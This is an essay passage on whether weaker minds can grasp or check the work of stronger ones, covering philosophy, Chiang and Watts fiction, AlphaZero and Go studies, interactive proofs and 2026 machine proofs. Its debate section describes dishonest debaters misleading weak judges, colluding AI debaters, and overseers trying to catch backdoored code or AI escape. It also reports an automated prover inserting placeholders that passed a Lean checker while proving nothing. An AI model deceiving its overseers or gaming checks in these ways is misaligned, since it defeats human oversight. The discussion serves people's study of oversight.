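Even if Egan is right, the practical gap could be enormous. One reader calls it disingenuous to describe something as comprehensible in principle if writing out the notes would take 10<sup>100</sup> times the life of the universe. Another points out that the chess program Rybka plays about 400 rating points better than Chessmaster on the same hardware. Egan's exception for real-time events also matters, because minds that share a world mostly deal with each other in real time.

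### Davidson's argument from translation

A reader of an interview with Egan connects Egan's view with the philosopher Donald Davidson, on whose account any aliens who think must be translatable. Davidson (1973), in *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme*, attacked the idea that people might have profoundly different conceptual schemes, or basic ways of organising experience. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson treats a scheme as a set of languages that translate into one another, so two minds have different schemes only if their languages do not translate. But an interpreter who could translate nothing could not judge that the other mind had radically different concepts. Davidson also remarks that when people do describe a contrast between two ways of thinking, they use "the equipment of a single language".

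This argument against closure has two premises. The first is that a thought beyond human reach would have to belong to a language that humans could never translate. The second is that anything humans could never translate would not count as a language. The untranslatable part of Golem's paradox illustrates the second premise, since on the page it is a string of letters and symbols that could equally well be a misprint.

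Under the second premise, whether something is a language depends on who is listening. McGinn suggests that humans might be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity theory. The children could translate almost nothing of a conversation between physicists, but the physicists would still be speaking a language. Adults can tell the children this. Humans facing a much stronger mind might have nobody to tell them, but they could still have indirect evidence. If aliens exchanged signals and then built a working power station, an observer who could decode none of the signals would have good reason to think the signals meant something.

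Translation is more likely to fail partially than totally. People might translate what a stronger mind told them about food and weather but make no sense of the rest. Davidson also doubted that partial failures could reveal alien concepts, because an interpreter can always attribute a baffling remark to a difference of belief. That explanation works well for a neighbour with odd opinions, but it is less convincing if the speaker's machines keep working, which suggests that the beliefs behind them are correct.

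Lem's 135-year sentence is consistent with Davidson's argument. It has a translation, as Davidson would require, but nobody lives long enough to hear all of it.

### A chimpanzee, a long proof and an aeroplane

A chimpanzee that cannot learn algebra is a plausible case of closure, because a longer or slower lesson would not help. Deutsch and Egan can accept this. They hold that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, so the chimpanzee's failure is not evidence about human limits.

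A participant in the LessWrong discussion finds it suspicious that the threshold should lie exactly where a primate becomes able to found an agricultural civilisation. But if crossing the threshold is what makes civilisation possible, the first species to cross it would also be the first to build one. Another participant points to people who could learn to carry out the steps of a Turing machine but whom nobody manages to teach linear algebra. A defender of Egan replies that a short attention span may stop them without showing that they lack the ability, much as the price of a textbook might. His opponent answers that "a limit is a limit". Much of the dispute over universality is about which obstacles to disregard when judging what a mind could do in principle.

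A proof of ten thousand pages is short by Lem's standards. At 400 words a page and 150 words a minute, someone reading without stopping could read it aloud in under three weeks. A mathematician who studied one page an hour for 2,000 hours a year would finish in five years. As one participant notes, a person who can get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length while remembering only a few equations at a time. The mathematician could therefore check every step, which is useful even without understanding, and still have no view of the whole. Mathematicians get that view by dividing a proof into lemmas, intermediate results they can use without recalling how they proved them. Someone who can explain how twenty main lemmas fit together understands the proof in the ordinary sense, just as a reader can grasp a long novel without having all of it in mind at once.

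Organisations already produce things that no single member fully understands. In the 1998 mailing-list debate between Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan wrote that he had heard this about the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel. He concluded that firms were already superintelligences. He did not think their consciousness was superhuman, but he argued that a chief executive's decisions drew on a superhuman amount of earlier work by others. Sullivan credited literacy, reliable contracts, property and prices with making this possible.

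His evidence about the 747 is hearsay, but the arrangement he describes is familiar. Somebody understands each part of the aircraft, so its design need not contain any thought beyond a human. Ten people could divide Golem's sentence in the same way, each listening for 13.5 years, but none of them would hear all of it. A fault in an aircraft may come from two parts that work on their own, and specialists who each know only one of them may miss it. A stronger mind that knew every part could look for such faults directly, while a firm has to arrange for the right people to talk to each other.

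### Learning in layers

Lem's vicious circle argument seems weaker if the learner can coin short terms while learning. Suppose that Golem's sentence has ten words, that each needs a ten-word definition, and that each word in those definitions needs one too, and so on until only ordinary words remain. At 150 words a minute, the translation grows as follows.

| Rounds of definition | Words in the translation | Time to say it |
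|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 10,000 | 67 minutes |
| 6 | 10 million | 46 days |
| 9 | 10 billion | 127 years |

Nine rounds are enough to reach roughly the length Lem gives, but the same terms may recur. If each of the nine levels had only a thousand different terms, a dictionary of them all would contain 9,000 definitions and 90,000 words, which a person could listen to in ten hours. The learner would begin with the thousand terms closest to ordinary language and use them to understand the next thousand. Nobody would have to hear the 127-year version, though learning the terms properly would take far longer than ten hours.

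Children learn arithmetic this way. A child who could express numbers only by saying "one and one and one", at one a second, would need 32 years to say a billion. After learning to add, multiply and use place value, the same child can write it in a few seconds. Vroedel's circle assumes that a person must take in the whole definition before shortening any of it, but arithmetic is a counterexample.

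Layers help only if the parts recur. If the ten billion words contained no repetition or pattern, the learner would have to take in all of them, in whatever order. Yampolskiy's counting argument has some force here, since most long sequences have no description much shorter than themselves. The figure of 21 gigabytes assumes that the translation is as unpredictable as ordinary speech, and a very repetitive text would carry much less information. Lem does not say how repetitive Golem's sentence would be. Deutsch's confidence that people can understand anything explicable rests partly on the assumption that the world has patterns that make such short cuts possible.

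Someone also has to find the intermediate terms. A weaker mind starting from the bottom may not know which of countless possible terms will be useful nine levels up, but a stronger mind that already understands the top level could choose them. If the weaker mind is closed to a concept, however, no choice of terms will help, because the layers can only combine concepts it can form.

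## Interpreting and teaching across the gap

A stronger mind may be able to teach a weaker one through layers of new terms but not want to, and the weaker mind may have only a finished result to work from. An interpreter then has to put that result into a form the weaker mind can use. The interpreter can be a person, a machine or an institution such as a scientific journal.

"Explaining" can mean four different jobs. Suppose a much stronger mind designs a battery that lasts a century and writes a paper about it. A translator must put the whole paper into a human language, leaving nothing out. A populariser gives the general idea and can omit most of the paper, as long as what remains is true. A reverse engineer takes the battery apart to work out its principles. A teacher succeeds only if the pupils can do something new afterwards, such as designing a battery for another purpose. Someone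 can succeed at one of these jobs without succeeding at another. Lem's 135-year sentence, for example, has a complete translation that would teach nobody anything. A violin teacher can pass on a skill that neither teacher nor pupil can put into words.

### Human scientists after the metahumans

In 2000, *Nature* printed Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", written as an editorial in a scientific journal of the future. Its fictional editors note that nobody has sent them original research for 25 years. The best scientists are now "metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them when they were embryos. Metahumans share their findings by digital neural transfer (DNT), which works only with brains like theirs.

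At first, human journals printed second-hand accounts of metahuman work, translated into human language. But without DNT, humans could not fully grasp the earlier findings behind each new one or use the new research tools properly. Meanwhile, metahumans kept improving DNT and relied on it more. Eventually the journals became popularisers, "and poor ones at that", as even the most brilliant humans found the translations puzzling.

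Intelligence is only part of the problem in this story. The editors compare the deprivation of a metahuman child who grows up without DNT to that of Kaspar Hauser, a German youth who claimed to have spent his childhood alone in a dark cell. Metahumans therefore owe some of their superiority to a better way to communicate, and Chiang does not indicate how much humans could understand if they had it too.

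Some human scientists leave the field. Others interpret metahuman work, which the editors call hermeneutics. They decipher the translated papers, and experiments have recently confirmed one reading of some ten-year-old publications on the genetics of tissue compatibility. They also reverse-engineer metahuman devices, hoping to learn the physics behind them rather than to make rival products. The most speculative group studies metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a particle collider under the Gobi Desert. The portable neutrino detector this group uses is itself a metahuman device that no human understands.

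Testing a reading by experiment is important because it can show interpreters that they are wrong, even if nobody can ask the original author. However, an experiment cannot show what a correct reading has left out, and a field that has just deciphered ten-year-old papers is far behind current research.

Critics in the story compare this work to Native Americans researching bronze smelting when European steel tools were already available. The editors reply that humans and metahumans are not competing, since the economy provides plenty for everyone, and that humans do not risk extinction or assimilation. A better reply might be that the comparison is inaccurate, because Chiang's scientists are more like a smith studying a steel knife to learn how it was made than like people reinventing an inferior technology.

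The editors are hopeful mainly because human researchers may notice applications that metahumans miss, since metahumans' advantages tend to make them unaware of human concerns. Their example is a therapy that would let an ordinary adult upgrade gradually to a metahuman level, an idea that might never occur to someone born at that level. The argument is plausible for small applications. But to develop this therapy, humans would also have to understand metahuman brains well enough to do it themselves, or persuade a metahuman to do it.

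The editors end by reminding readers that the inventors of the technologies behind metahumans were no smarter than they are. This is true in the story, but making a smarter mind does not require understanding what it later discovers. The editors' journal has also outlived its original purpose, so they have an interest in concluding that the remaining work is worthwhile.

### An interpreter who does not understand

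Siri Keeton, the narrator of Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006), interprets for a living. In his world, surgically altered specialists and self-improving computers produce answers that ordinary people can neither understand nor check. Customers can take the answers on faith or hire a "synthesist" like Keeton to simplify them. He compares the work to flattening a four-dimensional figure into two dimensions while praying that the distortion has not broken anything essential.

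Keeton does not claim to understand what he conveys. Surgeons removed half his brain in childhood to treat epilepsy, and he learned to get along with people by observing them and working out rules for how to behave. As an adult he reads experts the same way, from pauses and facial tics, and he can talk at length about "the irrelevance of semantic comprehension". When a woman he has just met asks how he comprehends the incomprehensible, he answers that it helps to find almost everyone else incomprehensible too, which she takes for a joke.

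*Network Ecologies* describes Keeton as a "Chinese Room", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook for handling the characters. The answers look fluent to Chinese speakers, but Searle concluded that neither the person nor a computer running a program understands Chinese. On this reading, Keeton passes on the form of the experts' knowledge without having the knowledge himself.

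An interpreter can transmit knowledge without understanding it, as a courier does by delivering a letter he cannot read to someone who can. But Keeton's customers cannot read the original, so he has to shorten it, and it is hard to see how he could choose what to leave out without knowing what matters. Mapmaking shows one way to do this, since a computer can flatten the globe into a map by a fixed formula, with no knowledge of geography, and a mathematician can prove which properties the map preserves, such as angles or areas. Keeton would need a similar guarantee for ideas. Watts gives him information theory and impressive vocabulary, but Keeton himself wonders whether his profession is a "consensual con".

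Keeton may also get more help than he admits. When the biologist Isaac Szpindel shows him a graph, Keeton's implanted reference system supplies only wavelengths. He has to ask what the graph means, and Szpindel tells him in plain words that alien machines are releasing complex organic chemicals into a planet's atmosphere. Szpindel does the interpreting here, and Keeton only has to remember the answer. The National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) objects to Searle's setup because nothing in the room extends the abilities of the person inside. A working interpreter has instruments, and often colleagues who will answer questions.

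Keeton can therefore pass on knowledge that something is true, if his methods are reliable, but little about why. Nobody in his position could tell whether his methods were reliable, because he would not notice his own mistakes and his customers could not check the originals. Chiang's scientists can judge their reliability better because they test their readings by experiment.

### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

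Chess offers a real case of people trying to learn from a stronger system. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in the program that human players lacked and teach them to four grandmasters.

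AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero selected with a worse line it had evaluated. At each step, the score *v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> should be higher than *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>, where *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the network's numbers for the better and worse lines. (The inequality is reversed if the plan is meant to avoid something.) Many lists of weights would satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most weights at zero.

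They looked for advanced ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. Two tests removed most of the candidate concepts, which were useless, familiar or specific to one position.

The researchers first tested whether another machine could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and a short period of training brought it to a level that would otherwise have required 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play. Requiring that the earlier version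 had not already learned the concept eliminated 97.6 per cent of candidates.

The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Together, the two tests left about 17 of every thousand.

All four grandmasters held current or former world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

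| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Beginners learn to count a queen as nine points and those two pieces as six, so the exchange looks bad. It works here, but would lose if the pawn were still on its old square. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas in them "not natural".

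All four players improved, but the experiment was small. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the variation between concepts implies one of at least 0.3. With the larger error, the gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone, but the evidence would be weaker.

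The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, although it did compare the student network with one trained on random positions. Some of the new puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, rather than learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the work a proof of concept. They think the general lesson would affect such experienced players less than weaker ones, because experienced players already look for unobvious ideas.

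Despite these limits, the experiment is relevant to the question about Keeton. The researchers could not fully describe the concepts they were teaching, and they warn that their descriptions may miss some of the depth. They chose the examples by calculation and relied on the grandmasters to understand them. An interpreter may therefore be able to teach something without understanding it, if the pupils already know the subject well and somebody can check their answers.

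### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers evidence from many more people. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. Strong Go programs later became widely available, so professionals could study with them every day.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim, Griffiths and colleagues used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

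Because a program rated the moves, a player who memorised the openings it rated highly would score better without knowing the reasons for them. The study also compares different periods, so other changes in training may have contributed. It does show that a weaker group can improve through exposure to a stronger system that does no teaching. The players could see the system's moves and try them out.

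### What makes a concept teachable

The chess experiment suggests that a pupil needs to know most of the surrounding concepts before learning a new one. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they expected the new ideas to lie just beyond what these players could find alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range, in which a learner can succeed only with help, the zone of proximal development. Even the student network had to know chess already, since the game is too complex to learn from a few examples of one idea.

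Human players and AlphaZero also had much in common to begin with. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although nobody had trained it to play like a human. Very different minds may arrive at some of the same concepts if they face the same problem. This is encouraging for interpreters, but chess has a small board and fixed rules. A stronger mind working on problems that humans have never met might share far fewer concepts with humans.

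Prior concepts can also hinder learning. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players have fixed ideas about which principles apply in which positions, such as keeping valuable pieces and protecting the king, while AlphaZero combines principles more freely. The grandmasters had to learn when to ignore a rule they had used successfully for years.

Examples help most if they show what to avoid as well as what to do. The researchers found each concept by comparing a good line of play with a worse one, and the grandmasters could compare their own attempts with AlphaZero's. But the grandmasters saw only part of its analysis. The researchers propose letting future pupils play their preferred move against the program, so they can see from its replies why their own plan fails.

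Practice is useful only if the pupil can find out whether an answer is right. In chess, this takes seconds. Chiang's scientists have devices and papers as examples, but they lack the earlier concepts and cannot properly use the tools, so they have little chance to practise. A human who wanted to learn how a stronger mind governs a city would have a similar problem, because the results of one decision might take decades to appear.

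A pupil can also learn a concept and still be unable to use it. AlphaZero's training rewarded the best possible play, while human players also try to exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time. A queen sacrifice that wins only after ten perfect moves may be a poor choice for a player likely to make a mistake along the way. A good teacher would have to choose ideas that suit the pupil's abilities, which may not be the ones the teacher values most.

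### Why a stronger mind might not teach

A lesson would seem very long to a mind that thinks much faster than its pupils. This may not matter much to a machine that could leave a slower copy of itself to act as tutor. The machine might still see no reason to teach people chemistry if it could give them a finished battery, since people who want to use a battery do not usually ask to learn the chemistry behind it.

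Some stronger minds might object to any interpreting or teaching. Keeton admits that specialists can see a synthesist as someone who mutilates their hard-won truths for powerful ignoramuses. Others might prefer pupils who stay dependent on them. A mind of the kind Chiang describes could be friendly and still never notice what humans want to know.

A stronger mind might still teach because it wants competent helpers or enjoys teaching, as many people do. Lem's Golem, for example, gives lectures. Neither motive follows from intelligence alone, so a weaker group cannot count on being taught just because its neighbour is able to teach.

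Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero even though it did not try to teach them, because researchers could record its internal numbers and run it as often as they liked. Such access makes a weaker mind less dependent on the stronger one's goodwill. Chiang's scientists lack it and have to study the collider under the Gobi Desert from outside.

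## Checking an answer without understanding it

A weaker mind may be able to check a stronger mind's answer even if it has no hope of learning how the stronger mind reached it. For example, finding the two 300-digit prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a 600-digit number is so hard that banks have long relied on the difficulty to keep messages secret. But if a stronger mind supplied the primes, a patient person could multiply them on paper in about three working weeks and compare the result with the original number. A match would show that the answer was correct, whatever the stronger mind's methods or motives.

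NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that some problems in NP are outside P, which would make finding a solution sometimes far harder than checking one. How much harder is also uncertain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow even the best method must be for one standard NP problem. If experts confirm the disproof, some searches are faster than people had assumed, though they could still take vastly longer than a check.

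Some true answers come with nothing obvious to check. The stronger mind can prove that a school timetable without clashes is possible by showing one. If none is possible, it has no single example to show, because the claim is about every timetable anyone could write.

### A dialogue about two graphs

A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A stronger mind can prove that two graphs are the same by supplying the renaming. With 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible renamings, and a computer trying a billion a second would need 77 years for them all, though cleverer methods are much faster. If the graphs differ, there is no renaming to supply, so the stronger mind can't prove the difference this way.

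In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to prove a difference through conversation. A weaker "checker" questions a stronger "prover" about graphs A and B:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The checker renames the points of the chosen graph at random and redraws it.
3. The checker shows the prover the new drawing and asks which graph it came from.
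4. The checker compares the reply with the coin.

If the graphs differ, a strong enough prover can always work out which one the drawing matches. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so the prover can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. A lying prover has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of guessing right in all twenty rounds.

Someone who cannot taste the difference between two wines can use the same method to test a friend who claims to taste it, by pouring the glasses out of sight. More intelligence does not help a lying prover, because the drawing contains no information about the coin, but a hidden camera that showed the coin would. The checker can be much less intelligent than the prover, as long as it can keep the coin hidden.

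### How far such dialogues reach

In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that conversations of this kind can settle every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This holds even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe to answer. Computer scientists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof and PSPACE for the problems that can be solved within that memory limit.

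One such question is whether White can force a win in a chess-like game with a very large board and a limit on the number of moves. A prover could convince a beginner that White can, though the beginner could not find the winning moves or follow the strategy behind them.

The method turns the question into a claim about the sum of a very long list of numbers. Suppose a formula has 50 variables, each either 0 or 1, and the prover claims to know the total of its values over all 2<sup>50</sup> combinations. That is about a million billion values, too many for the checker to add up. The prover therefore sends a simple curve that gives, for each value of the first variable, the total over the other variables. The checker confirms that the curve's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. Then it picks a random number, substitutes it for the first variable, and asks the prover to justify the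 curve's value there in the same way. After 50 rounds no variables remain, and the checker can work out the last value alone.

A prover who begins with a false total has to send a false curve. Two different simple curves meet at only a few points, so when the checker picks a point at random, the prover is almost always left with another false claim. The checker can test the last of these claims directly. The checker does little computation, but the prover may have to do an astronomical amount, and the theorem does not show that such a prover could physically exist.

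The checker in the graph test learns that the graphs differ, but not how. It already knew the right reply to each of its questions, so it learns nothing else from an honest prover's replies. A dishonest checker could show the prover a third graph and learn whether it matched A or B, so the full version of the test has extra safeguards. Shafi Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff named this kind of argument a zero-knowledge proof in 1985. By their definition, the checker could have written a convincing record of the conversation without the prover. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption is possible, every statement with a quickly checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. A stronger mind could therefore convince people that it held a proof of a famous conjecture without revealing any of the ideas in the proof. Chiang's human scientists could have been completely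 certain that metahuman results were correct and still had nothing to interpret.

### Talking without a shared language

In these dialogues, both sides know what the questions mean. In 2008, Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan asked what a weaker party could gain from a more powerful one if they had no language in common. In their model, the weaker party has a goal, such as the answer to a hard problem, and its partner would help anyone who spoke to it in the right way. The weaker party talks to the partner through every possible translation program in turn, starting with the shortest, and keeps an answer only if it passes a check. Similarly, a computer connected to an unknown printer could try one set of commands after another until a page came out.

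The method requires a "sufficiently helpful" partner. The weaker party must also have what *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) calls sensing, the ability to reproduce the verdict of a referee who knows whether that party has reached its goal. For hard problems, Juba and Sudan used interactive proofs as the check, so their method covers the problems in Shamir's theorem. They showed that no equally general method can cover any others.

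The weaker party gains only as far as it can tell success from failure. A tourist who speaks none of the local language can get coffee by trying phrases, because she will recognise coffee when it arrives. She could not get sound medical advice this way, because she might not be able to tell it from bad advice. Understanding in this theory also means only getting what one wants, so the tourist who gets her coffee has understood, even though she might not know which word meant "coffee".

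Trying every translator is also extremely slow. If the right one is 100 bits long, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> candidates of that length or shorter, and a page of ordinary text holds thousands of bits. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* describes later designs that would be much faster. The theorem could help people in practice only with such a speedup, or with clues from a partner who wanted to be understood.

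### Two strong minds before a weak judge

Another approach sets two strong minds against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it for AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, such as a person, picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them alone. Suppose one debater presents a calculation of 10,000 lines and the other says it is wrong. The judge can repeatedly ask the critic which half contains the first mistake, narrow the dispute to a single line in 14 steps, and check only that line.

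In theory, two perfect debaters can lead a quick but weak judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE. Irving and his co-authors also ran a small experiment on an easy task, with a program as the judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

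The halving method works only if the critic can find the mistake. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing any factor, so the honest critic may know that one of the thousand claims is false but not which one. A random guess would be right once in a thousand tries. If the critic guessed wrong, the judge would probably side with the dishonest debater. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem and usually credit it to Beth Barnes, who wrote about it in 2020.

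*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with an "estimator", which gives a probability for every claim the prover makes instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick one claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. In the prime number example, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9 per cent, which allows for one false claim among them. If the prover does not know where the factor is either, it has no good reason to call any of the probabilities wrong. If it does know, challenging the false claim would expose its own lie, and challenging a true one would correct the estimator by only a tenth of a percentage point.

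An honest prover can lose under the same rule. If the number really is prime, all thousand claims are true, but the prover can again improve each probability by only a tenth of a point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable, meaning that the conclusion must not depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Without stability, an honest estimator can still beat every false argument, but some true arguments may lose too. The judge would be safe from error but might get no answer to questions whose only known arguments were long and fragile.

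These results concern ideal players. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. It rated each model's general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, that model oversaw a stronger one still, and so on. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so four steps that each succeeded 85 per cent of the time would all succeed only 52 per cent of the time. The results below are for a gap of 400 Elo points, using the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success.

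| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The chance of success fell further when the system at the top was stronger. Debate did best because more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. This was true for questions about common misconceptions, but on another set of questions more capable judges were hardly more accurate. The figures depend heavily on the games and on the models used, which are now well behind the best. In the wargame, for instance, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues also assume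 that the two debaters really oppose each other, but acknowledge that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Machine proofs in 2026

Mathematicians had a real case of checking a stronger mind's work in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a human version of it on the same day. They had to discuss, simplify and improve the proof before others in the field could absorb it.

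People cannot give every machine proof that much attention, so researchers also use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A computer program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone who trusts the program and understands the statement of the theorem can accept the result without reading the proof. The statement still needs careful reading, because Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, and a statement that doesn't exclude division by zero may not mean what a mathematician expects.

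In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to put it into Lean and verify it. Mathematicians generally accepted the result because the Lean code ran as it should, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But they had very little idea why the theorem was true, because they found the 166-page paper almost unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that for now it "doesn't teach us much".

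In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a further gap. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) identifies a lemma for which the paper claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, so the code does not verify the written argument. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, the Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no one has fully checked.

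On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

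Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, because the failures affect how far anyone should trust a proof without a Lean version. Suppose the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and gave false proofs for 2 per cent of the rest. Then 73 of its 423 proofs, about one in six, would be false. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one of OpenAI's ten answers to an earlier set of research problems turned out to be wrong after the company had been confident in it.

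A human referee who needed two weeks for each manuscript would take almost 28 years to read all 722. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 papers in his own field and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Others were delighted, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said the release began a new era for mathematics.

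At a Royal Society meeting in London at the end of October, many mathematicians complained about impenetrable papers and secrecy. OpenAI had just claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. In principle, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it held a valid formal proof without revealing any of it. Until OpenAI releases its proof, other mathematicians can rely only on the company's word and the committee's eventual opinion.

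Park argues that formal checking uses up human mathematical knowledge and cannot replace it. When one team used an automated system to translate the Erdős disproof into Lean, the library lacked the advanced number theory it needed. The system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team finished the translation only by assuming the two deepest results without proof. Park is arguing for public funding of mathematics. Machines may yet write the missing parts of the library, as they wrote the Lean code for Navier–Stokes. Even then, a person would need to be able to tell a placeholder from a definition to know what a successful check had established, and the library would not give them that ability.

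### What has no formal statement

Someone must choose a question before anyone can check an answer. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of its October problems itself, because they were so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. A correct proof also does not show that a result is new or important. According to Scientific American, mathematicians who examined one of OpenAI's earlier results found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

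The choice of question matters more when people act on the answer. Suppose a town asks a stronger mind where to build a hospital, and receives a proof that one site gives the shortest average ambulance journey. Another site might make the worst journey shorter, and the town cannot use mathematics to settle whether it should care about the average or the worst journey. The townspeople could ask the stronger mind about that too, but they could not check its advice the way they can check the proof.

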